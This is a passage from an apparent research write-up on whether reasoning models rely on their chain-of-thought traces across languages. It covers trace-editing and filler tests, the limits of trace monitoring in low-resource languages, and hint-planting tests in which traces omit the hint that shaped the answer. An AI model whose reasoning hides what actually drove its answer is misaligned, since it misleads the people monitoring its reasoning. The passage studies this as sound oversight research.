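| Edits that really changed one word | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Only groups with at least 30 responses | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Gemma and Qwen only | −0.06 | −0.06 |

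The third row is included because the editing model often changed more than it should have. Only 67 per cent of its English edits and about half of its Bengali and Swahili edits were single substitutions.

The slope for knowledge questions shrinks but remains significant in every row except "correct answers only". The difference from reasoning questions is no longer significant in the last three rows. That difference is more robust in the filler test, which needs no editing model. There is therefore fairly good evidence that these models rely more on their traces for knowledge questions in low-resource languages, though most of the range in resource level comes from Swahili and Yoruba. The evidence that this pattern is specific to knowledge questions is weaker.

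Zhao and colleagues' results suggest a broader version of the hypothesis, in which a model relies on its trace when it can't get the answer from memory or by unwritten calculation. This would explain why R1-Qwen-32B could ignore a wrong number in English. But the model lost 16 per cent of its accuracy because of the wrong number in English and 65 per cent in German, even though its latent reasoning scores for the two languages are nearly equal, at 0.53 and 0.51. Something else must also make English different. Perhaps the model had much more practice at correcting itself in English.

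Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring a model by reading its traces may be most informative in low-resource languages, where researchers do it least. This is true in the narrow sense that the traces often had more influence on the answer, but the answer they led to was often wrong. Usable Yoruba answers were right 31 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. One wrong word in the trace also left 65 per cent of the Yoruba answers to knowledge questions unchanged.

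### Relying on a trace and disclosing the real influence

All these tests measure whether the trace affects the answer, but not whether it mentions everything that affected the answer. Researchers check for omissions with tests like the one Sun describes. They plant a hint that changes the answer, such as a note that an expert favours option B, and look for it in the trace. According to Resck and colleagues' summary of other work, nearly all traces omit the planted hint, in every language tested.

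A trace can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the bank's model is given a hint that a Hindi message is spam. Its trace lists two signs of spam, a request for money and an urgent tone, and concludes that the message is spam. Changing "urgent" to "routine" in the trace changes the verdict, so the model relied on the trace. But the trace leaves out the hint that led the model to list those signs.

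A trace can also be accurate when the answer does not depend on it. A model might recall that Ottawa is the capital of Canada and write a trace that reports just that. Replacing the trace with dots would not change the answer, so the test would show no reliance on it. Lower reliance in English than in Yoruba therefore does not prove that the English traces are false or that the Yoruba traces are complete.

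A trace is faithful if it discloses what influenced the answer and the answer relies on it. Running tests of both properties on the same questions would show how often they disagree in each language. One could plant a hint in a Yoruba question, record whether the trace mentions it, then alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. Yoruba speakers or a program tested on Yoruba should check for mentions, because a missed mention would look like a concealed influence.
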